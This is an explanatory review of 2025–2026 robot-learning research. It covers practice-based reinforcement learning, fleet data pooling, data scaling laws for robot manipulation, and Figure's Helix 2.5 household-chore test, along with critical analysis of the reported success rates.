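| Task and time limit | Practice attempts | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
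| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success still below 90% |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Build, label and stack a box, 600 seconds | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at building and at labelling |

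These are large gains from a few hundred attempts, although practice doesn't always help right away. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and rose only after the second. Most of the remaining failures in that task were attempts that ran out of time.

Going by the espresso figures, speed seems to have improved more than reliability. If the success rate ended above 90% and the failure rate halved, the success rate must have started above 80%, so better reliability alone could have raised throughput by at most about an eighth. But according to the company's announcement, the success rate for espresso more than doubled. The two accounts can't both be right about the failure rate, though both report that throughput more than doubled.

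Amin and colleagues also used practice to remove one mistake. They laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, the robot folded the shirt with the collar up 97% of the time. They credit this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but the paper's appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned by itself.

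Physical Intelligence also filmed long runs. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight according to the paper, or from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night according to the company's announcement. It also folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home that was new to it, which took over two hours, and assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. The videos show that the robot could recover from enough of its errors to keep going for hours, but they can't establish a failure rate because they were selected.

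### RL Token and the last millimetre

Recap retrains a model with billions of parameters after each batch of attempts, which is slow if the only problem is a screw that keeps slipping off the screwdriver. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method from the same company, which leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network on top of it.

The researchers first fine-tune π0.6, the model behind π*0.6, on one to ten hours of demonstrations of the task. They also train an extra network to squeeze the model's internal representation of the scene into one short list of numbers, the RL token. A decoder has to reconstruct the full representation from this list, so the list must keep the important information. Then they freeze all of this and train two small networks while the robot practises. The critic estimates Q(x, a), the expected return if the robot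 makes movement a in situation x. The actor takes the large model's suggested movement ã and edits it, and training adjusts the actor to minimize the average of

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

The first term rewards movements that the critic rates highly, and the second penalizes straying from the suggestion, where β sets how strong the penalty is. Each edited movement covers 10 steps with 14 numbers per step, so the actor chooses 140 numbers at a time. During training, the computer hides the suggestion half the time, since otherwise the actor could copy it. The actor and critic are small enough to update hundreds of times a second on the robot's own computer, so the robot's behaviour can change after every attempt.

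Xu and colleagues chose four tasks whose outcome depends on a few seconds of precise work: driving a 3-millimetre screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger. The tip of the screwdriver is 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so tilting it by one degree moves the tip by nearly 2 millimetres. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The robot was already fairly reliable on the charger and Ethernet tasks, and it became about three times as fast in the difficult phase.

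For the Ethernet task, the researchers also fine-tuned the large model by imitation on a mix of demonstrations and human corrections, as in DAgger. The resulting policy succeeded about as often as the RL Token policy, which was trained by reward, but gained much less speed. This supports the idea that imitation limits how fast a robot can work, even when it includes corrections. The RL Token policy also found a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. If the plug caught on the port, the robot kept pressing and wiggled the plug slightly until it slid in.

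The gains apply to narrow skills. In the basic tests, the robot started just before the difficult phase, for instance already holding the zip tie. When it had to do the whole task, it succeeded less often, because errors in picking up and lifting objects left it in a worse position to start the difficult phase. It still did substantially better than before practice. During training, a person also had to decide when the small network should take over from the large model, although a final round of fine-tuning can teach the large model to decide this.

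### The laundromat and the warehouse

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence reported on two commercial trials. Weave, which builds home robots, had a robot folding customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Ultra, which builds industrial robots, had robots packing online orders in warehouses. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives figures it attributes to Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine of 92% autonomy for the laundry robot and 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds, for the packing robot.

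*The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence and partners, 2026) defines autonomy in the laundry trial as the percentage of total time in which the robot worked without help. Remote staff stepped in when a fold wasn't going to be presentable. Over an eight-hour shift, 92% autonomy leaves about 38 minutes of human control. The figure doesn't show how many garments needed help or how often staff stepped in. A robot that needs five seconds of help every minute scores about 92%, and so does one that works alone all day apart from a single 40-minute breakdown, but only the first needs someone constantly on call.

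Ultra also published a video of a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, which would mean about 17 minutes of help in eight hours. If calls for help never overlapped, one person could look after 27 such robots, compared with 12 at 92%. Some calls would overlap in practice, so the real numbers would be lower. The packing rate probably also includes human help, because Ultra's staff intervene when the model makes mistakes.

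Both companies used π0.6 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, without the reinforcement learning that produced π*0.6. The trials are therefore good evidence that robots trained by imitation can do paid work with human backup, but they aren't evidence for Recap. Data from the job itself helped. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in pretraining, interventions per laundry load fell by 50%, and the number of times the robot missed two or more grasps in a row fell by 42%. Ultra also gets new training data from the interventions it has to make anyway.

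### Practice across a fleet

A company with many robots can pool their experience. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT. Recap had produced a separate specialist policy for each task, but Wang's team trained one policy on eight tasks at once, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea. The robots sent data from their attempts, and from occasional human corrections, to a shared training system that kept sending back improved versions of the policy. After a few hours of practice, the policy succeeded 95% of the time on average.

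The biggest gains came on jobs that took three to five minutes. Wang and colleagues explain that a value function can combine useful parts of different attempts. If one robot prepares tea well but spills it, and another starts badly but pours well, the policy can learn the good half of each. Their value function also predicts the whole range of possible outcomes, because an average could hide a method that rarely succeeds but the robot could learn to repeat.

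*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a simpler method, without a value function, on up to 96 robots. When an attempt fails, the computer takes roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. It never imitates the failed movements, which are used only to select training examples. In a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% (95 of 120 trials) to 98.3% (118 of 120) on two robots that had contributed no training data.

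Larger fleets generally produced better policies in this study. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and it's unclear how much of the improvement came from having many different robots and how much from having more attempts. The policy had also learned from demonstrations and human corrections before this stage, so the robots were improving a skill that people had already taught them.

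### The costs of practising on real robots

After each attempt, someone has to unfold the shirt, empty the box or pull out the cable. In the Ethernet experiment, Physical Intelligence needed two hours to collect 15 minutes of robot data because of resets and other overhead. The 96-robot study used no new demonstrations or corrections, but operators still reset the scene and judged every attempt. Using more robots therefore creates more of this work, even if nobody has to steer them.

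Physical Intelligence hopes to automate some of this, for example with a model that judges whether an attempt succeeded. Any mistakes in those judgements would directly affect training. The success rule matters a lot, since the robot learned to fold the orange T-shirt with the collar up only after collar-down folds counted as failures.

Practice also wears out hardware, and it takes time even when nothing breaks. During the 96-robot run, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or roughly once every 35 hours for each robot. A laboratory with one robot could easily tolerate that rate, but the operators of a large fleet have to plan for it. The researchers built a system that restarted failed robot software while the other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

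Trying new movements is more dangerous near people. Recap's reward counts only the steps and the final outcome, so a robot that swings a hot cup close to someone's arm isn't penalised for it unless it spills the coffee or a person marks the attempt as a failure. The penalty for each step also encourages the robot to move faster. RL Token limits exploration by keeping movements close to those the large model generates, and an operator can take over at any time. These measures make wild movements less likely, but a movement only a few centimetres from the usual one can still hit a hand. Robots that practise around people would also need limits on speed and force that training cannot change.

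Such costs are one reason to doubt that real-world practice will become the main way robots improve. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder predicts that robot learning will follow the path of language models, with imitation on a very large scale first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. Commercial users still rely mainly on imitation. The companies that work with Physical Intelligence, for example, usually respond to a robot's failures by recording more demonstrations.

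## Scaling up the data behind GEN-1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1

The history of language models suggests that recording far more demonstrations could keep improving robots. As developers trained language models on more text, prediction error fell along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, so they could estimate how good a bigger model would be before paying to train it. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that language datasets have doubled in size about every six months since the early 2010s. Most of that text already existed, but robot developers have to produce their data, so the cost of an hour of recording matters a great deal.

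### Recording without a robot

Teleoperation requires a robot, a set of controls and a skilled operator wherever the recording takes place. A person can instead hold the robot's gripper and do the task directly. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, describe the design that most later projects build on. It is a 3D-printed gripper with two soft fingers, a trigger to close them, and a GoPro camera. The gripper costs $73 in parts, and the camera and accessories cost $298. A recording becomes training data in five steps:

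1. The wide-angle camera films the fingers and the objects in front of them. Two small mirrors at the edges of the picture show the scene from other angles, which helps with judging depth.
2. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from the shifting picture and the camera's motion sensors. Markers on the fingers show how far they are open.
3. The computer expresses each future position and angle of the gripper relative to the current one. "Ten centimetres forward" means the same thing in any kitchen and on any arm.
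4. Software removes movements that the chosen robot could not make.
5. The robot gets the same fingers and the same camera, mounted in the same place, so its images look almost identical to those in the recordings.

The third step was important. In a test where the robot had to set an espresso cup on a saucer with the handle pointing the right way, it succeeded in all 20 trials when the policy output relative movements. When the policy output positions measured from a fixed point, the robot failed in 15 of 20 trials, probably because of small calibration errors.

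In the cup task, Chi and colleagues recorded demonstrations more than three times as fast with the handheld gripper as by steering a robot with a 3D mouse. In another task, which involved tossing objects into bins, the teleoperator didn't record one successful demonstration in 15 minutes. Better teleoperation controls exist, so the usual difference in speed may be smaller. A handheld gripper also fits in a bag, and three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor places. This took 12 hours of work in total, or about 30 seconds per demonstration. The resulting policy succeeded in 43 of 60 trials in two unfamiliar places, a café table and the top of a fountain. A policy trained only on recordings from the laboratory failed all 20 of its trials there, and the arm didn't move towards the cup.

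With handheld recording, the reconstructed position was off by about 6 millimetres on average, which is accurate enough for handling a cup but not a small screw. People also make movements that a robot arm can't copy, and they may only find out after the recording session. *RUMI* (2026) describes a headset that overlays an image of the robot on the scene, so the person notices an impossible pose immediately. The recordings also contain none of the policy's own mistakes, which DAgger was designed to capture. *HIL-UMI* (2026) addresses this by checking new recordings against the current policy to find the situations where the policy most needs demonstrations.

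### What ten times more data buys

Most scaling laws are power laws. If a policy fails at a rate F₀ after training on an amount of data D₀, its failure rate with an amount D is

F(D) = F₀ × (D/D₀)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly failures decline. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, and fitted a curve to each experiment. The average exponent was 0.276, so ten times as much data multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−0.276), or 0.53, removing nearly half of the failures. The table applies the paper's averages to a robot that starts with a 60% success rate.

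| Type of task | α | Success rate after ten times more data | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 0.389 | 84% | 6 times as much |
| All experiments | 0.276 | 79% | 12 times as much |
| Unseen tasks | 0.155 | 72% | about 90 times as much |

The first tenfold increase in data is clearly worthwhile, but further increases help less. At the average exponent, going from 60% to 99% success would take about 640,000 times as much data. Some of the fitted curves also level off at a failure rate above zero, in which case no amount of data would be enough.

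These exponents are rough. Sartor and Thompson left out the 13% of experiments with exponents outside the range they considered plausible, including any in which more data made the robot worse. Many experiments had only three data points. *Physical AI* adds that each point usually rests on tens or hundreds of trials, so a wide range of exponents would fit the data. The exponents for robots describe failed tasks, while those for language models describe prediction error, so Sartor and Thompson's finding that robots improve faster than language models with more data means little.

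The exponents also don't account for how precise the job is. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports experiments on inserting pegs, stacking blocks and rolling a ball, in which the failure rate again followed a power law. For a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations N depended on the permitted error P roughly as

log N = a + b/(P − c)

where a, b and c are constants for the task. As P approaches the limit c, the amount of data needed grows without bound. If the second term multiplies the data by 10 at one tolerance, halving the distance to the limit makes that factor 100. Extra data is therefore a much cheaper way to improve at putting shoes on a shelf than at fitting tight connectors.

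### From GEN-0 to GEN-1.5

The company Generalist AI was the first to test scaling with hundreds of thousands of hours of manipulation data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes models trained on 270,000 hours of data from homes, warehouses and workplaces. At the time, the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. The company calls the smaller models' plateau ossification, meaning that their parameters settle and they can't learn more. A developer who trained only a 1-billion-parameter model might therefore wrongly conclude that more data was useless.

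Generalist AI also fine-tuned models that had seen different amounts of pretraining data on 16 sets of tasks. The prediction error after fine-tuning followed a power law in the amount of pretraining data:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

Here L is the error on recordings held back from training, and D_c is a constant fitted to the task. More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons. The gains were large with only 5.6 hours of data for the task, but the highest success rates, up to 99%, came with over 550 hours.

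GEN-1, introduced in April 2026, reached such rates with much less. Generalist AI pretrained it on more than half a million hours from people using wearable devices, and none from robots. About one hour of robot data per task was then enough to adapt the model to both the task and the robot's body. The company published comparisons for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
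| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

In its videos, a robot also folds 86 T-shirts in a row and packs blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. At a 99% success rate, a run of 1,800 would be practically impossible, so block packing must be far more reliable. The company chose which tasks to show, and it acknowledges that others did not reach 99%.

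Pretraining clearly helped, since GEN-0 did much better than the same kind of model without it. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is much weaker evidence for scaling. The dataset roughly doubled, which at Sartor and Thompson's average exponent would reduce a failure rate of 36% to about 30%, but the actual rate fell to 1%. Most of the improvement probably came from the other changes, including reinforcement learning, human guidance during fine-tuning and new ways of running the model.

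The successor, GEN-1.5, needs even less data for a new task. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, the model receives a single recording of 3 to 12 seconds as part of its input and tries to repeat the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten small training updates on five minutes of recordings per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. The company had not deliberately included these tasks in the pretraining data, but it didn't rule out that the data contained similar recordings. The model's prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pretraining.

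### Xiaomi's test in new homes

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives more detail about how success grew with data. In the first of two training stages, the policy learned from over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. People could not have labelled so much material, so the researchers cut it into short clips and had a vision-language model describe how the gripper and objects moved in each one. This took about two weeks. The policy learned to produce the movements that would bring about the described change.

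The second stage used about 10,000 hours of data to adapt the policy to real robots and ordinary instructions. More than 7,200 of those hours came from Xiaomi's own robots, and Xiaomi (2026) says it recorded this data in real homes. The company still needed many hours of teleoperation, but only a tenth as many as it needed of handheld recording.

To measure the effect of the first stage, the researchers pretrained versions of the model on up to 20,000 hours of data and put each through the same second stage. They then tested the versions on four tasks, including storing shoes and tidying a sofa. The tasks were in the second-stage data, but the homes and objects were new.

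| Handheld pretraining data | Success rate in new homes |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

As the pretraining data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.30. This is close to Sartor and Thompson's average, although it comes from a newer model and a different type of data. If the trend continued, pretraining on all 100,000 hours would give a success rate of about 85%. The researchers did not test this, because their computing budget limited the scaling experiments to 20,000 hours. With 20,000 hours of data, success also rose with model size, from 61% for the smallest version to 79% for the largest, which has about 10 billion parameters.

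Xiaomi also fine-tuned the full model on four tasks absent from its robot data, such as refilling a printer and loading laundry. After training on a total of 36 hours of new recordings, the model succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 fine-tuned on the same recordings. Each model had only 40 trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. For its previous model, described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the company had collected 338 hours of teleoperation for taking apart Lego and 400 hours for folding towels.

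### Prediction error, fine-tuned success and new tasks

Claims that robots follow scaling laws can refer to three measurements. The first is prediction error, the distance between the policy's movements and those in recordings held back from training. It is easy to measure without a robot and gives the smoothest curves. *UniWAM* (2026), for example, reports a neat scaling law for datasets of 250 to 5,000 hours.

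Low prediction error doesn't guarantee success. The error is averaged with about equal weight on every moment, so a policy that follows the long approach to a cup almost perfectly can score well even if it closes the gripper too early. The average also leaves out situations the robot gets into through its own mistakes. In the experiments with GEN-0, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and UniWAM, success rose as prediction error fell. But Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that the error often failed to track real performance, and scored robot trials instead. *Physical AI* concludes that nobody has yet established a dependable link between prediction error and success.

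The second measurement is the success rate after fine-tuning, such as GEN-1's 99%. It indicates how useful a model is to a company that can record an hour of its own data, but not how the robot would perform on its first day in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The third is success on new tasks without any training on them. In RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded 80% of the time on single skills and 57% on combinations of skills that it had trained on. On combinations it had never seen, it succeeded 32% of the time. That was about twice the best earlier result, so better models succeed more often on new tasks, but still much less often than on tasks they have trained on.

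Without fine-tuning, even familiar skills can improve slowly as data grows. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from AGIBOT's research team, reports a test of 100 tasks with new scenes and objects. The model predicts both the robot's movements and how the scene will change. It succeeded 17.1% of the time with 300 hours of robot data and 44.1% with 30,000 hours. A hundredfold increase in data therefore removed only a third of the failures, which gives an exponent of about 0.09. The robot tended to do better on skills that its data covered well, with a correlation of 0.80 between coverage and success rate.

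### More places, fewer repetitions

Hours are a poor measure of a dataset if many of them show the same thing. Lin, Hu and colleagues investigated this by collecting over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and running more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They trained separate policies for each task, starting with pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In one experiment, they recorded each task in 32 places, with a different object in each, then trained policies on various subsets of the recordings. They ran all tests in new places with new objects. Testers scored each step out of three points, and the researchers converted the total to a score between 0 and 1.

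For the mouse task, the distance from a perfect score shrank with the number n of place-and-object pairs as

1 − score = 1.263 × n^(−0.683)

Ten times as many places would cut the shortfall to about a fifth. By this formula, a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 places. For pouring water, the exponent was 0.579, so the same score would require about 3,200 places. Both estimates are long extrapolations from six data points, the largest of which is at 32 places.

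Recording more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and 64 objects, scores levelled off at about 800 of the more than 6,400 demonstrations the team had. Once there were 16 places, recording extra objects in each one also made hardly any difference. The researchers therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places.

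This is good evidence that variety matters in simple tasks, where 50 demonstrations already cover most of what there is to learn. Lin, Hu and colleagues expect harder tasks to need more repetitions, and they did not test whether a policy could learn new tasks. Generalist AI also says that quality and variety matter more than volume, but its published evidence is thin. The company compared eight pretraining datasets without giving their sizes, and the resulting prediction errors differed by less than 5%.

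### The 100,000-year gap

The gap Goldberg described, 100,000 years of data against one, is the best-known reason to expect slow progress. Goldberg also explains why each obvious way to close it is difficult, which is a stronger argument than the numbers alone.

Teleoperation produces at most an hour of data per hour of work. Simulation is good enough for flying and walking, but in manipulation an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images. Factory robots work around the clock, but they mostly repeat the same motions, and companies save little of their data. General-purpose robots could collect the varied data companies need, but companies can't build those robots without that data.

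Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so the dispute is about how long that will take. According to The Robot Report, his argument responds to executives such as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to do surgery, factory work or housework within a few years. Roboticists also disagree about it, and *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a formal debate they held in 2025.

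One reply is that there are other sources of data. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that in November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of a million-hour collection. It combines first-person video with tracking of people's heads and hands. *EgoScale* (2026) reports a scaling law for such human video, too. The table shows the lengths of the main datasets in years of continuous recording.

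| Dataset | Type of recording | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Robot | over 10,000 | 1 |
| GE-Act 2.0 | Robot | 30,000 | 3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, first stage | Handheld gripper | over 100,000 | 11 |
| GEN-0 | Manipulation by people | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | Manipulation by people | over 500,000 | 57 |
| NVIDIA's full collection | Human video with tracking | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's estimate for language and vision | Text and images | about 880 million | 100,000 |

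The largest collections are now about a hundred times larger than the one Goldberg cited, although they lack the robot motor commands that his argument requires. Closing the rest of the gap, to 880 million hours, would take about 1,700 years at 10,000 hours a week. It would take about five years if a million-hour dataset doubled every six months, as language datasets did. Generalist AI's growth so far looks closer to a steady rate, since adding 10,000 hours a week to GEN-0's dataset for five months gives roughly the size of GEN-1's. Text datasets could double so quickly because most of the text already existed, whereas someone has to spend an hour performing each new hour of manipulation.

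Better algorithms could make much of the gap irrelevant. A year of reading is not equivalent to a year of handling objects, and no one knows how many hours of data a general-purpose robot needs. Policies like Xiaomi's start from a vision-language model, so they benefit from some of the 100,000 years of reading without anyone having to collect that data again. Better training can also reduce the data needed for each task. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. This reduction helps a lot if a company wants a robot to pack phones, but less if it wants a household robot that must handle thousands of tasks without a separate dataset for each.

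Goldberg's own answer is to put robots to work and save what they record. Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines have collected 22 years of data in four years. The company made them reliable enough to sell by combining learned models with conventional engineering, where people explicitly program geometry and motion planning and test each part separately. The data then helped the company move from sorting parcels to stacking them. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but it does mean that customers pay for the recording. However, the data is repetitive. If the results of Lin, Hu and colleagues carry over, another million parcels in the same warehouse would teach a robot much less about kitchens than a few hundred hours in different homes.

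## Helix 2.5 tested in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure, a humanoid robot company in San Jose, California, pays people around the world to film themselves doing chores at home and uses the videos as training data. In September 2026 it tested whether a robot could apply what it had learned from such videos in homes it had never entered. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and brought in Figure 03, a humanoid that is 173 centimetres tall and weighs 61 kilograms. A model called Helix 2.5 controlled the robot's whole body. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced the test on 17 September and linked to the company's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*.

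### Three chores with no partial credit

The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Junghwan Park's Korean summary of the write-up, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the rules and results. The last column shows the results for a version of the model without pretraining on human behaviour.

| Chore | Condition for success | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Without pretraining |
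|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
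| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, put down the towels without arranging them, or messed up the bedding. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

The robot had to get every item right to complete a task, so its success rate on single items was much higher than its score for whole tasks. If it was equally likely to succeed with each of 14 toys, and each attempt was independent, its chance of success per toy was about 94%. The same calculation gives 89% per towel, so the robot was probably more reliable with a toy than with a towel, even though tidying had the lowest score. To tidy 90% of living rooms, it would need to succeed with about 99.3% of toys.

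The time limits were generous. The Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) reported in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) that, in Figure's videos, the robot tidied one room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. In the tidying video, a person handed the robot its basket, and the robot missed its first grasp of the last item and tried again from another angle.

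### What the robot had and hadn't seen before

The homes were new to the robot, and so were the toys, towels and bedding, which Figure had set aside before the test. An AI model compared these objects with the data used to teach the three chores, and people reviewed the result. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were the ones already in the homes.

Figure had already fine-tuned Helix 2.5 on each of the three chores with data from other places, producing a separate policy for each. It used the same three policies in every home. The experiment therefore can't show whether the robot could do an unfamiliar chore, or whether a single policy could do all three.

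The pretraining data probably contained plenty of similar chores as well. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that none of the three made up more than 1.90% of that data, but the dataset is very large. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, puts the rate of collection at about 35 minutes of human activity per second, or 50,400 hours a day. At that rate, 1.90% of a single day's recordings would be almost 1,000 hours before filtering, more than twice what Xiaomi had once collected by teleoperation for folding towels.

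Testing in new homes is still useful, because beds differ in height and some stand against a wall. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, learned from data recorded where the robot would work, and a company that had to record new data for every customer would struggle to sell many robots. Tencent Technology also reports that Helix 2.5 used half as much task-specific data as a Helix 02 policy for the same task and reached a similar success rate.

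### The effect of pretraining

To measure what the human videos contributed, Figure trained two sets of policies with the same network design, settings and task data. One set started from random parameters, and the other from a model pretrained on the videos. ifanr (爱范儿) reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) that the evaluation was blind. The policies without pretraining succeeded in 35 of 420 trials. Figure gives this rate as 9% in its text and 8% in its chart.

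This is strong evidence that the videos helped, because nothing else differed between the two sets. However, the policies without pretraining were a weak baseline. Many developers now start from a vision-language model, as Physical Intelligence, Xiaomi and Figure itself (with Helix 02) have done. Helix 2.5 started from random parameters and learned only from human behaviour before fine-tuning. Pretraining on human video was much better than no pretraining, but the comparison didn't test whether it is better than starting from a vision-language model or from recordings with handheld grippers.

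Figure also pretrained four models on increasing amounts of human data, up to eight times the smallest amount. The error in predicting the robot's next movements fell smoothly with each doubling. GeekPark (极客公园), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), explains that the company used the three smaller models to forecast the error of the largest. The forecast was off by only 0.54% of the total change, but it covers just one doubling, and prediction error is an imperfect guide to how often a robot finishes a chore.

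### How certain is the 56%?

If n trials are independent and the success rate is p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 237 successes in 420 trials, the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 52% and 61%. Each chore had 140 trials and a margin of about 8 points. The difference between beds and towels could easily be due to chance, but the robot was almost certainly worse at finishing the tidying than the other two chores.

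The trials were not independent, however. Each home hosted 14 of them on average, and trials in the same home share its floors, lighting and furniture. If a bed stands too close to a wall for the robot to get past, the robot may fail every time it tries to make that bed. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same home. If ρ is 0.1, the margin grows to about 7 points, and if ρ is 0.2, to about 9. In the extreme case, where every trial in a home has the same result, 420 trials are worth only 30 and the margin is about 18 points. Even then, the 48-point gap between the policies with and without pretraining would be too large to put down to chance, since its own margin would be about 20 points.

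Figure also reported at least one success in each of the 30 homes, but a robot that succeeded only 20% of the time in a home would still have a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 trials. The margins also apply only to homes like those in the sample, which were all rentals in one region. GeekPark's reporter thought these rentals still looked like well-lit show homes.

### Two critics

Tony Zhao, co-founder of the competing home-robot company Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and said the robot failed almost half the time. Sunday had reported that its own system folded clothes in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. GeekPark warns against comparing the two results directly, because Sunday counted one garment per attempt and Figure required four towels in a row. But a robot with a 99.1% success rate per item would still fold four in a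 row 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%, so the stricter rule explains only a small part of the gap. The items and the robots also differed.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, went further and argued that Figure's numbers prove imitation learning does not generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time, so a robot could fail to generalise even if it did equally well in new and familiar homes. A better measure is how much the success rate drops when the home changes. In Figure's comparison, a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the test site did about as well as Helix 2.5 did in unfamiliar homes, which suggests that many of the 183 failures would have happened in familiar homes too. Because the comparison involves two different models, it would be more convincing to run the same Helix 2.5 policies in homes where Figure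 had recorded their training data.

### Turning human video into robot movements

Since video contains no motor commands, researchers have to estimate what the robot would have done in the person's place. A typical method works like this:

1. Software estimates the 3D positions of the wrists and finger joints in every frame. It also estimates how the camera moved, because a camera worn on the head moves along with the person.
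2. The computer expresses the path of each wrist relative to its current position, as in the handheld-gripper projects.
3. It converts the finger positions into joint angles for the robot's hand, which is called retargeting.
4. The policy trains to predict these movements from the images and a written description of the task, much as it would with recordings from another robot.
5. A smaller set of robot recordings, often of the same tasks that people performed, teaches the policy how its own body differs from a human one.

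A simple form of retargeting looks for the joint angles q that minimize

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(q) − s·hᵢ‖²

Here hᵢ is the position of the person's fingertip i relative to the wrist, fᵢ(q) is the position of the corresponding robot fingertip, and s corrects for the size of the hand. Suppose the robot's hand is 10% larger, so s is 1.1. If a person grips a cup with thumb and index finger 8 centimetres apart, the formula places the robot's fingertips 8.8 centimetres apart, which is too far apart to touch the cup. Retargeting methods therefore need extra terms to preserve contact, or the policy has to learn the correction from robot data.

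Walking through a room transfers from people to robots more easily than grasping does. In 2025 Figure used only human video to train an earlier Helix model to navigate. *Project Go-Big* reports that people filmed everyday activity in homes owned by the property company Brookfield, and that a robot trained on this video could follow commands such as "go to the fridge". The model output three numbers, which set how fast the robot moved forwards, moved sideways and turned. These numbers mean nearly the same thing for a person and a humanoid, and the robot does not have to touch anything.

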